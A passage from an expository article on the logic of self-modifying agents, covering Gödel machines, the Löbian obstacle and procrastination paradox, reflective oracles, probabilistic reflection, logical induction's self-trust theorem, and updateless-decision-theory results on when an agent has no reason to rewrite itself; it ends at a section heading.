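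If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search, so comparing a switch with keeping the current program includes every replacement the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for another one. A proof that a switch is useful also covers all the further rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" of self-improvement into one.

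Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's theorem is compatible with their finding that the machine cannot justify obviously good rewrites. The theorem describes how good a switch is once the machine has proved it useful, but doesn't guarantee that the machine can find such a proof. It also assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and remarks that humans could not do much in such cases either. But humans can do more than the machine in this case. The designers believe that the machine's theory is sound, so they can conclude that a successor with the same theory would be safe, which the machine cannot prove.

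Comparing the switch with staying is a separate difficulty. The machine cannot rule out the lucky faulty proof described earlier, so it has no upper limit on the value of staying. Schmidhuber also considers a weaker rule, under which the switch only has to be at least as good as staying, but this rule needs an upper limit too.

Discounting can give a machine a reason to act now, because later rewards count for less. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine could earn the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program is busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. To add some numbers, suppose each press earns 1 and each step of delay halves a reward's value. Starting now is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the machine spends even one more step on the set-up, it can get at most 1, whatever proofs it accepts afterwards. It can therefore prove that switching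 to the lever now is better without trusting its own theory.

This works because the machine can calculate what pressing the lever will earn. If the replacement is another Gödel machine that will rewrite itself based on proofs nobody has seen yet, the current machine must also show that the conclusions of those proofs will be true. Löb's theorem prevents it from showing this if both machines use the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares note that the replacement could use a weaker theory, but consider this undesirable.

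### Agents that can predict one another

Discounting also matters for agents that don't use proofs. An agent could try to predict its successor by running the successor's program, but if that program does the same with its own successor, the simulation may never end. An oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, may not help. A machine with an oracle for whether ordinary programs halt can predict those programs, but generally not other machines with the same oracle.

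*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for ideal predictors. Any ordinary oracle makes some hypotheses available but cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for them. A stronger oracle can, but it also makes new hypotheses available, and it cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for those. As with the ladder of theories, each reasoner must be stronger than whatever it reasons about.

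Reflective oracles avoid the regress by sometimes answering at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines them by how they answer questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may give either answer or choose at random. Consider a machine that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is a single oracle that handles all such machines.

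An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, such as waiting and pressing. It describes a coin whose chance of heads is ½ plus half of waiting's expected utility minus half of pressing's. If the expected utilities are 0.5 for waiting and 0.3 for pressing, the chance is 0.6. The agent asks whether heads is more likely than not, gets the answer yes, and waits. Agents that share an oracle can reason about one another in this way, and no agent in a line needs a weaker oracle than its parent.

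Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that no program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. Its estimates eventually settle close to the right values, though nobody can tell when they have.

These agents can still procrastinate. A forum post mentioned earlier puts them in the button story, where each agent must press the button unless a later agent is certain to press it. If that is certain, the agent may press or not. Let bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses.

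1. Suppose bᵢ is below 1. Then the probability for the agents after i is below 1 as well, since a press by any of them would count towards bᵢ.
2. So agent i must press, which makes bᵢ equal to 1. This contradicts the supposition, so bᵢ is 1 for every i.
3. If every bᵢ is 1, no agent has to press. The oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever does.

Each probability depends on the next one, and none of them has to correspond to an actual press. Discounting prevents this. Suppose again that pressing the button gives a utility of 0.3 and that each step of delay halves the value. The value for agent i is then 0.3 if it presses, and half the next agent's value if it waits. If some agent's value were above 0.3, that agent would have to be waiting, so the next agent's value would be twice as high, the one after that four times as high, and so on. The values would soon exceed 1, the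 maximum utility. So no agent's value is above 0.3, waiting is worth at most 0.15, and every agent that finds the button unpressed presses it.

The same post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to restrict utility functions to *continuous* ones, under which sufficiently late acts make only a small difference, and then to prove that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. Leike and colleagues later proved a result of this kind, showing that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute a policy that maximises expected discounted reward, given the agent's beliefs about the other agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version with corrected proofs. Both papers are about players in a game, not agents that build successors, but they support the idea that continuity was the missing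 condition.

### What continuity excludes

If a utility function is continuous, then for any amount, however small, there is a date after which events can change total utility by no more than that amount. Discounted goals and goals with a deadline are continuous. The goal "somebody presses the button on some day" is discontinuous, because two histories can be identical for a billion days and still differ completely in value if somebody presses the button the next day in one and nobody ever does in the other.

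Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, points out that a utility function must be continuous if a program can calculate it from a complete history of the world. The program has to stop after reading a finite part of the history, so the rest cannot matter much. If nobody presses the button in that history, the program can never safely report failure. Demski thinks the goal may be legitimate, in which case the requirement that utility be computable must be dropped. One could instead welcome the result because it rules out the goal that causes the paradox.

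Demski's alternative is an agent that assigns expected utilities directly to events and updates them as time passes. Suppose it gives probability ½ to the button never being pressed, ¼ to a press on the first day, ⅛ to a press on the second, and so on. The probability of an eventual press starts at ½, then falls to ⅓ after one day without a press and ⅕ after two. These numbers are easy to calculate, even though no program can calculate the utility of a complete history. Demski does not claim that this solves the logical problem.

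A reviewer of Demski's post objects that such convenient beliefs may be rare. Suppose somebody picks a program at random and will press the button if and when it halts. This process is easy to simulate, but no program can calculate the probability of an eventual press. A line of agents whose choices depend on long proof searches may resemble this example more than Demski's. The reviewer also doubts that agents need uncomputable utility functions.

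### Outcomes that should last for ever

The discussion under the forum post raises a more direct objection to continuity. A continuous utility function implies that there is some finite length of time for which a wonderful civilisation could exist, then die out, and be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Many people who want a good outcome to last for ever would disagree, and the post's author was unsure whether continuity is what we want.

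Suppose a civilisation is worth 0.9 at every step. With a discount factor of one half, its whole future is worth 1.8. An act that raises the value of the first step to 1 but destroys the civilisation after five steps is worth about 1.84, so the agent may perform it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent would refuse to destroy the civilisation so soon, but it would accept destruction after about 9,100 steps for the same gain.

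This case has a good reply, because "the civilisation never ends" is already a Π1 statement without discounting. The designers can require two proofs for each act, one that it never leads to the end of the civilisation and one that its discounted value is at least that of the fallback. Together, the two requirements are still a Π1 statement, so a sound line of agents can pass them on. The fallback must also be safe, because the agent uses it whenever it finds no proof.

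That reply is not available for goals the agents have yet to achieve, such as pressing the button on some day or founding a civilisation that then lasts for ever. Discounting more slowly does not help enough, because no continuous utility function can always stay within 0.49 of the undated button goal, which is worth 1 if somebody presses and 0 otherwise. Such a function would give at most 0.49 to the history with no press and at least 0.51 to every history with one. But a history with a late enough press matches the history with no press for as long as we like, so continuity requires their values to be almost equal.

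Discounting therefore restricts the goal, which is consistent with the general claim. Someone who cares less about later results loses nothing, because the discounted goal is the one they wanted. But discounting can lead to the wrong choice if the goal is to succeed eventually, no matter when. Suppose an agent can either make a single attempt to press the button now, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or build a successor that is certain to press it ten steps later. Building the successor is the better choice for the undiscounted goal. With a discount factor of one half per step, however, the successor is worth about 0.001, against 0.6 for the attempt, so the agent makes the attempt. With a factor of 0.999 it builds the successor, but it would choose the risky attempt again if the certain press were more than 510 steps away.

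## Probabilities in place of proofs

Discounting changes the goal so that a line of agents can pass it on. An alternative is to keep the goal but require less than a proof that a successor can be trusted. People seldom have a proof that their judgement tomorrow will be sound, but they expect it to be about as good as today's and plan accordingly. Löb's theorem is about what a theory can prove, so an agent that needs only 99 per cent confidence in its successor might avoid the Löbian obstacle.

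### Knowing one's own probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a system of this kind in 2013. Alfred Tarski had proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The system has a predicate for probability instead of truth, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

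Let ℙ be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of a formal language. ℙ is *coherent* if we can assign weights to models, adding up to 1, so that ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. If we use only models of a theory T, the theorems of T get probability 1 and contradictions get 0. To let sentences mention probabilities, we add a symbol P to the language, meant to stand for ℙ. Coherence alone does not make P match ℙ, since an agent with coherent beliefs could give φ probability 1 and still be certain that P(φ) is 0.

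We could require that ℙ(φ) lies between two fractions a and b exactly when the agent is certain that P(φ) does. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that no coherent function meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is below 1". If ℙ(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that P(G) is below 1, so it is certain of G, which makes ℙ(G) equal to 1, a contradiction. If ℙ(G) is 1, the agent is certain of G and therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, so the requirement puts ℙ(G) below 1, which is also a contradiction.

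Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction, the *reflection principle*:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A slightly weaker converse follows. If the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then in fact a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. The agent can therefore know each of its own probabilities to within any margin, but not always exactly.

Yudkowsky's post announcing the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates this with the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent". If the agent gave the sentence 40 per cent, the reflection principle would make it certain that the probability was above 30 per cent. It would then be certain that the sentence was false and give it probability 0. If the agent gave it 20 per cent, the same reasoning would raise the probability to 1. Only 30 per cent is stable. The agent is then certain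 that its probability is between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, or in any narrower range around 30. But it gives a 30 per cent chance that the probability is very slightly below 30, and a 70 per cent chance that it is not.

"A tiny bit" here means less than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. An ordinary gap below 30 per cent would be at least 1/n for some such n, and the agent is certain that the gap is smaller than that. The probability can therefore fall below 30 per cent only in models that contain nonstandard numbers.

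Theories of truth face a similar choice. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes two principles: if A is true then A, and from a proof of A we can infer that A is true. Together they lead to a contradiction, so the theories fall into two families, depending on which principle they reject. The probabilistic system keeps a version of both principles but gives up exactness.

The proof that a suitable ℙ exists uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. Each coherent function has a list of facts about its own values, such as "P(φ) is between 0.2 and 0.4". Other coherent functions may assign probability 1 to every statement on that list, and the theorem guarantees that at least one function does so for its own list. The proof does not show how to compute such a function. Yudkowsky stressed that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and a worked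 example of an agent using it to rewrite itself.

### Löb's theorem with a margin

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would bring the obstacle back. Such a theorem might be that any system that proves "if P(φ) is at least 90 per cent, then φ" also proves φ.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilities. It relies on the fact that if something is provable, it is provable that it is provable. With probabilities, this step loses a little precision. From "P(φ) is at least 90 per cent", the agent can conclude only that it is certain that P(φ) is at least some slightly lower figure, such as 89.99 per cent. Löb's argument uses a sentence B equivalent to "if P(B) is at least 90 per cent, then φ". Because of the lost precision, the argument might establish only "if P(B) is at least 90.01 per cent, then φ", which is weaker than B. The margin can be as small as we like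 but never zero, so the argument never establishes B itself.

The probabilistic theorem is also false. Let φ be a contradiction. Its probability is 0, so by the reflection principle the agent is certain that P(φ) is below 90 per cent. This makes it certain of "if P(φ) is at least 90 per cent, then φ", because the condition fails, but it is not certain of φ. With provability in T in place of probability, the same conditional is T's own consistency statement, which T cannot prove.

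This removes one barrier to trust but does not show that the agent can trust itself about every sentence. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 90 per cent", and suppose the agent is certain of "if P(H) is at least 90 per cent, then H".

1. H is false whenever P(H) is at least 90 per cent. The agent can therefore be certain of that conditional only if it is certain that P(H) is below 90 per cent.
2. This is what H states, so the agent is certain of H, and ℙ(H) is 1.
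3. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(H) is above 90 per cent. This contradicts step 1.

A sensible agent would not want such strong trust anyway, because about one in ten of the things it believes with 90 per cent confidence should turn out to be false. It only needs to consider φ about 90 per cent likely when it learns that its successor does.

A related result, Payor's Lemma, does carry over to probabilities. It states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, it proves x. *Löb's theorem*, a forum page, mentions the lemma as a possible route to a probabilistic version of the theorem.

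1. Since x implies □x → x, the system proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x, so the system proves □x → x.
3. It therefore proves □(□x → x), and by the assumption again, it proves x.

The proof still works when □x means "P(x) is at least 90 per cent", provided the system assigns its theorems a probability of at least 90 per cent, proves that it does, and proves that P never makes a sentence less likely than another sentence that provably implies it. Unlike Löb's proof, it doesn't need the step from □x to □□x, so no margin is lost. But the lemma needs a stronger premise than Löb's theorem to yield x, so it limits trust less.

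### Nearly certain that somebody will press

The probabilistic Löb theorem fails, but this does not settle whether the agents' beliefs are true. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system of Christiano and colleagues is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. Fallenstein showed this in a technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. The derivation below is a reconstruction from the reflection principle and may differ in detail from Fallenstein's.

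It assumes that ℙ is coherent, assigns probability 1 to the theorems of T and satisfies the reflection principle. T contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. All the agents have the beliefs given by ℙ. Agent n presses the button if P("an agent after n presses") is below 99 per cent, and otherwise waits. ℓₙ is the probability that ℙ actually assigns to "an agent after n presses".

1. Any agent after n+1 is also after n, so ℓₙ₊₁ is no greater than ℓₙ.
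2. Suppose some ℓₙ is below 99 per cent. Then ℓₙ₊₁ is too.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P("an agent after n+1 presses") is below 99 per cent. Agent n+1 presses under exactly this condition, so they are certain that it presses.
4. They are therefore certain that an agent after n presses. This makes ℓₙ equal to 1, which contradicts step 2.
5. So ℓₙ is at least 99 per cent for every n. Every agent waits, and nobody ever presses.

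The false belief comes from the reflection principle in step 3. If the agents correctly gave a later press a low probability, they would know that they did, and they would infer that the next agent was about to press. The only stable beliefs are therefore those that are confident of a later press, and every agent who holds them waits. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that the proof for this logic resembles the one for reflective oracles but does not use recursion to define a later press.

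Making each agent stricter than the last does not help. Suppose agent 0 waits only if it is at least 90 per cent confident of a later press, agent 1 requires 99 per cent, agent 2 requires 99.9 per cent, and so on. If ℓₙ were below agent n's requirement, ℓₙ₊₁ would be below the next agent's higher requirement, and steps 3 and 4 would again give a contradiction. So every agent's requirement is met. Each ℓₙ is at least as large as every later ℓ, and therefore at least as large as every later requirement. Those requirements approach 100 per cent, so ℓₙ is exactly 1.

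The agents are now certain that somebody presses. But by the reflection principle, for each n, they are also certain that agent n's confidence exceeds its requirement, and so that agent n waits. Their beliefs are like those of someone who is sure that some ticket wins a lottery with infinitely many tickets, but gives each ticket probability zero.

Coherence allows this because it only requires the weights to add up over models, and some models are nonstandard. All the weight lies on models in which the first press comes on a nonstandard day, as in the letter example. The proof used no special feature of ℙ, so every coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle for such a T puts weight on nonstandard numbers in this way.

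Small margins do not help, because the failure does not come from small errors adding up. The agents know each relevant probability as precisely as they like and are right about every particular day. Their only error concerns the endless sequence as a whole, and no finite observation could correct it. A deadline removes the problem here too, because the last agent able to act would be certain that nobody would press after it, so it would press.

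Having the agents believe the reflection principle as well as satisfy it would not repair this. The *Walkthrough* explains that a contradiction would follow if ℙ gave probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency. The button example shows that even a small positive probability is too much. Let R be the statement "P is coherent, gives the theorems of T probability 1 and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence". In a model where R holds, the argument about the strict agents applies to every agent, including those with nonstandard numbers, and shows that none of them presses the button. Since ℙ gives probability 1 to somebody pressing it, ℙ gives R probability 0. The agents therefore satisfy the principle but are certain that R is false. Similarly, none of the theories in the procrastination theorem could prove that the trust continued all the way along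 the list.

### Beliefs as market prices

The function ℙ is a finished set of beliefs, with no account of how an agent could arrive at it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them as it runs. According to a comment in *Löb's theorem*, the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after the discovery of logical induction.

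The program works like a stock market. A share in the sentence φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day n means that ℙₙ(φ) is 50 per cent. During trading, a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. Each trader buys and sells shares using a strategy produced by a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

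This condition forces prices to reflect patterns before the prover confirms them. If nobody has an efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles near 10 cents for large n. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling those shares. The program sets prices by combining all the efficient traders into one and using a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

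A sentence can also refer to its own price. An example, for each n, is "on day n, my price will be below 80 cents". Traders buy it if they expect the price to be below 80 cents and sell it if they expect the price to be higher. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The 30 per cent sentence had a similar solution, but here the probabilities are computable, and each day's price is an ordinary number that anyone can look up afterwards.

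A logical inductor that starts from PA can also learn to trust theories. For any computable function f, it assigns a probability on day n to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for ZFC if ZFC is consistent, although ZFC proves much more than PA. This is a gain for an agent whose successor might use stronger axioms, because the ladder of theories only allows trust in weaker theories. But the probability of the unrestricted statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it, and no theorem of PA rules out a contradiction coded by a nonstandard number.

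### The self-trust theorem

The prices are also consistent with the market's expectations of its own later prices. For each day n, let f(n) be a later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), and let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that a program can write out efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between ℙₙ(φₙ) and the market's expectation on day n of the price of φₙ on day f(n) tends to zero as n grows. If traders could foresee that a price would rise next week, they would buy now and push it up immediately.

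The self-trust theorem goes further and considers what the market would think of φₙ if it learned that the later price would be high. Let qₙ be the price of φₙ on day f(n), and let pₙ be some threshold. Let Sₙ be a dial that reads 0 if qₙ is at most pₙ, rises steadily as qₙ goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and reads 1 above that. The width δₙ may be very small. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼ₙ for the market's expectation on day n. The theorem is

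𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) · Sₙ) ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ) gives the rough reading: given that the later price of φₙ will be above p, φₙ is at least p likely to be true. An agent might now think that a bridge design has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If it learned that after another year's thought it would give the design more than 95 per cent, it would raise its estimate to about 95 per cent or more.

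The theorem needs the dial because it would be false with a sharp cut-off at 50 cents. Let φₙ be the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be at least 50 cents, the market should treat φₙ as false, however high that price will be. With the dial, the market is given only that the price will be around or slightly above 50 cents, so its probability for φₙ is about 50 per cent.

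This is a small but definite limit on trust, because an agent that knew its successor's exact price for φₙ would not adopt it. Philosophers have found a similar problem with rational belief. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* starts from the natural idea that if you learn that the rational degree of belief in A is r, you should believe A to degree r. Even very weak versions of this idea conflict with plausible principles about conjunction and proof. Logical inductors satisfy only an approximate version, and their prices fully obey the laws of probability only in the limit.

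Dividing by 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ) is also informative only if 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ) stays well above zero. If the market becomes ever more certain that the later price will not be high, 𝔼ₙ(Sₙ) shrinks towards zero, and so do both sides of the formula. The permitted shortfall may then be as large as the quantities compared, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the market's estimate given a high later price. An agent therefore gets useful trust from the theorem only if the probability it assigns to a later change of mind stays well above zero.

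### What "in the limit" leaves open

The theorem compares today's beliefs with those on one later day, f(n), which a program can compute and which may be extremely distant. An agent can apply the theorem to its tenth or thousandth successor by choosing a different f, but it cannot apply the theorem to all later days at once. If it chains comparisons from each successor to the next, the errors add up, and the theorem does not guarantee that an endless series of errors has a finite sum.

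The guarantee also concerns long sequences of cases and implies nothing about any particular day. If we replaced the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make unlimited profits from a million days of bad prices. An agent deciding once, on day 1,000, whether to build a successor therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether its prices are reasonable yet. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor.

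A proof-based agent with a sound theory can rely on the first successor it licenses. With logical induction, the agent's trust eventually covers many more sentences, but the time at which this happens is unspecified.

The theorem covers undated statements such as "the locked door opens on some day", since φₙ can be any sentence. The theorem prover eventually settles statements with a deadline, and traders who were right collect their dollar, so somebody could profit from systematically wrong prices. But if the door never opens, and the theory cannot prove that it never opens, the prover never settles the undated statement, and its price can stay high for ever. The self-trust theorem then makes today's prices agree with tomorrow's, but both can be wrong.

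Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this cannot be fully repaired. If a computable method's beliefs are consistent in the limit, checking more and more instances of universal statements, such as "the door is closed on every day", cannot make it certain of all the true ones.

### The market and the button

*Logical Induction* does not include the button story, but its theorems are enough to work it out. Suppose agent n uses the prices of day n and presses the button unless ℙₙ gives at least 99 per cent to "some agent later than n presses". Each day's prices are computable, so a program can check whether any given agent would press. A program that checks agents n+1, n+2 and so on in turn will therefore halt if one of them would press.

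1. Suppose infinitely many agents would press. Then all of these search programs halt.
2. A logical inductor learns such patterns, however long the programs run. The price of "an agent after n presses" on day n therefore approaches 1.
3. From some day on, the price is always above 99 cents, so no agent presses. This contradicts step 1.
4. So only finitely many agents would press. After the last of them, every agent waits, with at least 99 per cent confidence in a false statement.

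The earliest agents might press before the market's probabilities reflect the pattern. But if the designers first run the market long enough for its probabilities to become reasonable, no agent ever presses. For any computable deadline, the market comes to assign almost no probability to the search succeeding by then, yet it keeps at least 99 per cent on the search succeeding eventually. As in the system of Christiano and colleagues, the remaining probability is on nonstandard days.

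Unlike before, rising standards make a difference here. Suppose that agent n waits only if its confidence in a later press is at least 1 − 1/(n+1), and that the market starts from PA.

1. Suppose only finitely many agents would press, and let N be the last. Then "an agent after N presses" is false.
2. Every agent after N waits, so the price of "an agent after n presses" approaches 1. A press after a later day n is also a press after N, so the price of the fixed sentence "an agent after N presses" approaches 1 as well.
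3. That sentence is a false Σ1 statement, and PA proves no false Σ1 statements. The limiting price of a sentence that the theory does not prove is always below 1. This contradicts step 2.

So infinitely many agents would press, and a line of agents eventually presses the button, whichever day it starts. The agents that wait are right to expect a later press, and their confidence approaches certainty. But an agent presses whenever its confidence falls short of its own standard, and this keeps happening.

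The finished function ℙ cannot produce this result, because all its agents use the same completed beliefs, which give some unprovable sentences probability 1. The market's agents use unfinished beliefs, and the probability the market gives a sentence approaches 1 only if its theory proves the sentence. As in the sound sequence with a search limit, the button gets pressed because some agents fail to establish a true statement in time.

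The rising standard helps only because each agent can do the job itself. If the button is behind the locked door, an agent whose confidence falls short of the standard has no safe act to fall back on. It has to rely on its successor's estimate that the door will open some day, and such an estimate may stay high forever even if the door never opens. How an agent should use these probabilities to choose between acts is a separate question about its decision rule.

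## Expected-utility agents that see no reason to rewrite themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that use probabilities to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Such an agent keeps its present design unless it prefers another, so it only has to lack a reason to change, whereas a proof-based agent must show that a successor is acceptable before building it.

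Abram Demski explained the motive for this work in a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post from November 2024. Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

### Trust without a proof

Demski and colleagues compare an agent at two moments, such as morning and evening. The morning agent trusts the evening agent if it would not prefer to modify the evening agent when given the opportunity. This trust depends on which modifications are available. The morning agent might prefer to keep the evening agent if the only alternative were a random program, but to replace it if something better were available.

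Under standard conditions, this kind of trust is closely related to trust in beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) summarises a philosophical result that an agent is willing to let an expert with the same values decide on its behalf if and only if it would adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them. But that result concerns delegation in general, so an agent that would leave one particular choice to its successor may still disbelieve much of what the successor concludes.

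Researchers had proved earlier that some agents would not rewrite themselves. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent chooses its next act and its next policy together, and switches policy only if the switch is strictly better. A switch never is, so the agent keeps its policy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reached a related conclusion without a utility function that penalises rewriting. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the 2016 result requires that the agent judge the future by its present utility function, that it can predict how a rewrite would change its later policy, and that the utility function not itself favour rewriting. An agent that can predict its later policy does not need the Vingean principle, which was the main source of difficulty for proof-based agents.

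### Plans made before the evidence

A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, including its memories. Some acts are self-modifying, and each of these comes with a list of the later choices it forces. Each self-modifying act also has a counterpart that looks the same but modifies nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so, and no observer could tell the difference.

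Any policy with rewrites can therefore be turned into one without them by replacing each rewrite with its look-alike and writing the forced acts directly into the plan. Demski and colleagues call the result the *effective policy*. They assume that there is always exactly one, which excludes endless loops of rewrites.

Most decision theories tell an agent to update its beliefs on what it observes and then choose the best act. An agent that does this can have a reason to rewrite itself, even when all its beliefs are correct. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $45 on average and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates refuses.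 Before the toss, it would therefore rewrite itself to pay, if it could.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays. UDT has two versions. In both, 𝔼 is the expectation under the agent's original beliefs, u is utility, and π\* is the agent's own policy.

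- UDT 1.0 considers each observation o separately and takes the act a with the highest 𝔼(u | π\*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1 considers whole plans and adopts the policy π with the highest 𝔼(u | π\* = π).

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and must choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. UDT 1.1 compares plans for both choices and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 presses green only if it thinks the other choice has more than a one-in-three chance of being green. If it expects the other choice to be red, it presses red and can end up with $5.

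### The first two theorems

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes only that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues call this *fairness*. Under this assumption, the world may reward or punish agents for what they do, but not for how they reach their decisions or what kind of processor they run on. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because a world could otherwise punish any agent that did not rewrite itself.

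The proof takes one step. A policy that includes rewrites is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains no rewrites. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it might still do so in a tie.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, leaving later agents nothing to decide and so no question of whether to trust them. UDT 1.0 is closer to what a successor needs, since an agent using it makes each choice while unsure about the others.

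But UDT 1.0 can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In the game with two buttons, an agent that expects its second choice to be red would like to press green and force the second choice to be green too. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's acts, judged separately, is at least as good as the act the agent would take.

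Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a rewrite at some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy is just as good overall. The new assumption then implies that the look-alike in that policy is at least as good as the rewrite, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues admit that the argument depends mostly on a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

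### Reasoning about one's own rule

The third theorem requires the agent to reason about how it will choose. For example, the agent might be able to rewire itself in the morning so that it takes the bus in the evening, instead of choosing freely then between the bus and walking. The theorem needs five assumptions.

- *Limited self-modification*: a rewrite forces exactly one other choice, and the forced act is not itself a rewrite.
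- *Fine-grained fairness*: rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then taking the bus anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: consider the best pair of a morning act and an evening act. The agent may not know what the evening half of this pair is. Even so, if it assumes that it will take that half, whatever it is, it must expect at least as much as the best pair is worth.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the evening act that is best on its own is also the evening half of the best pair.
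- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 at every observation.

V(x, y) is the expected utility of doing x in the morning and y in the evening, and V(x) is the expected utility of doing x in the morning with the evening left open. In the maxima below, x ranges over morning acts that are not rewrites.

1. V(rewire) = V(pretend, bus), by fine-grained fairness. Limited self-modification ensures that there is only one forced act to include.
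2. V(pretend, bus) ≤ max V(x, y), because the right side is the value of the best pair.
3. max V(x, y) ≤ max V(x, "the evening half of the best pair"), by faith in joint argmax. The evening act is now only a description.
4. By action coordination, this description picks out the same act as "whatever UDT 1.0 chooses this evening".
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 chooses. Assuming it adds nothing, so the value is simply max V(x).

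Rewiring therefore has no higher expected utility than the best morning action that leaves the evening's choice open. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing whether it will take the bus, as the Vingean principle requires.

Each assumption rules out a different reason for an agent to rewrite itself. Fine-grained fairness fails if somebody pays robots to rewire themselves, or if the new circuits save power and the saving has value in itself. Action coordination fails in the game with two buttons, where red is the best second choice on its own but the best pair is green and green. An agent could also sensibly bind itself in advance if it doubted that its evening self would follow the rule, perhaps because that self might be drunk or hacked.

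An appendix to *Understanding Trust* proves a variant that assumes a simpler form of faith but stricter coordination. The stricter condition is that learning one of its own choices must never change which act the agent thinks is best elsewhere.

### A choice as good as known

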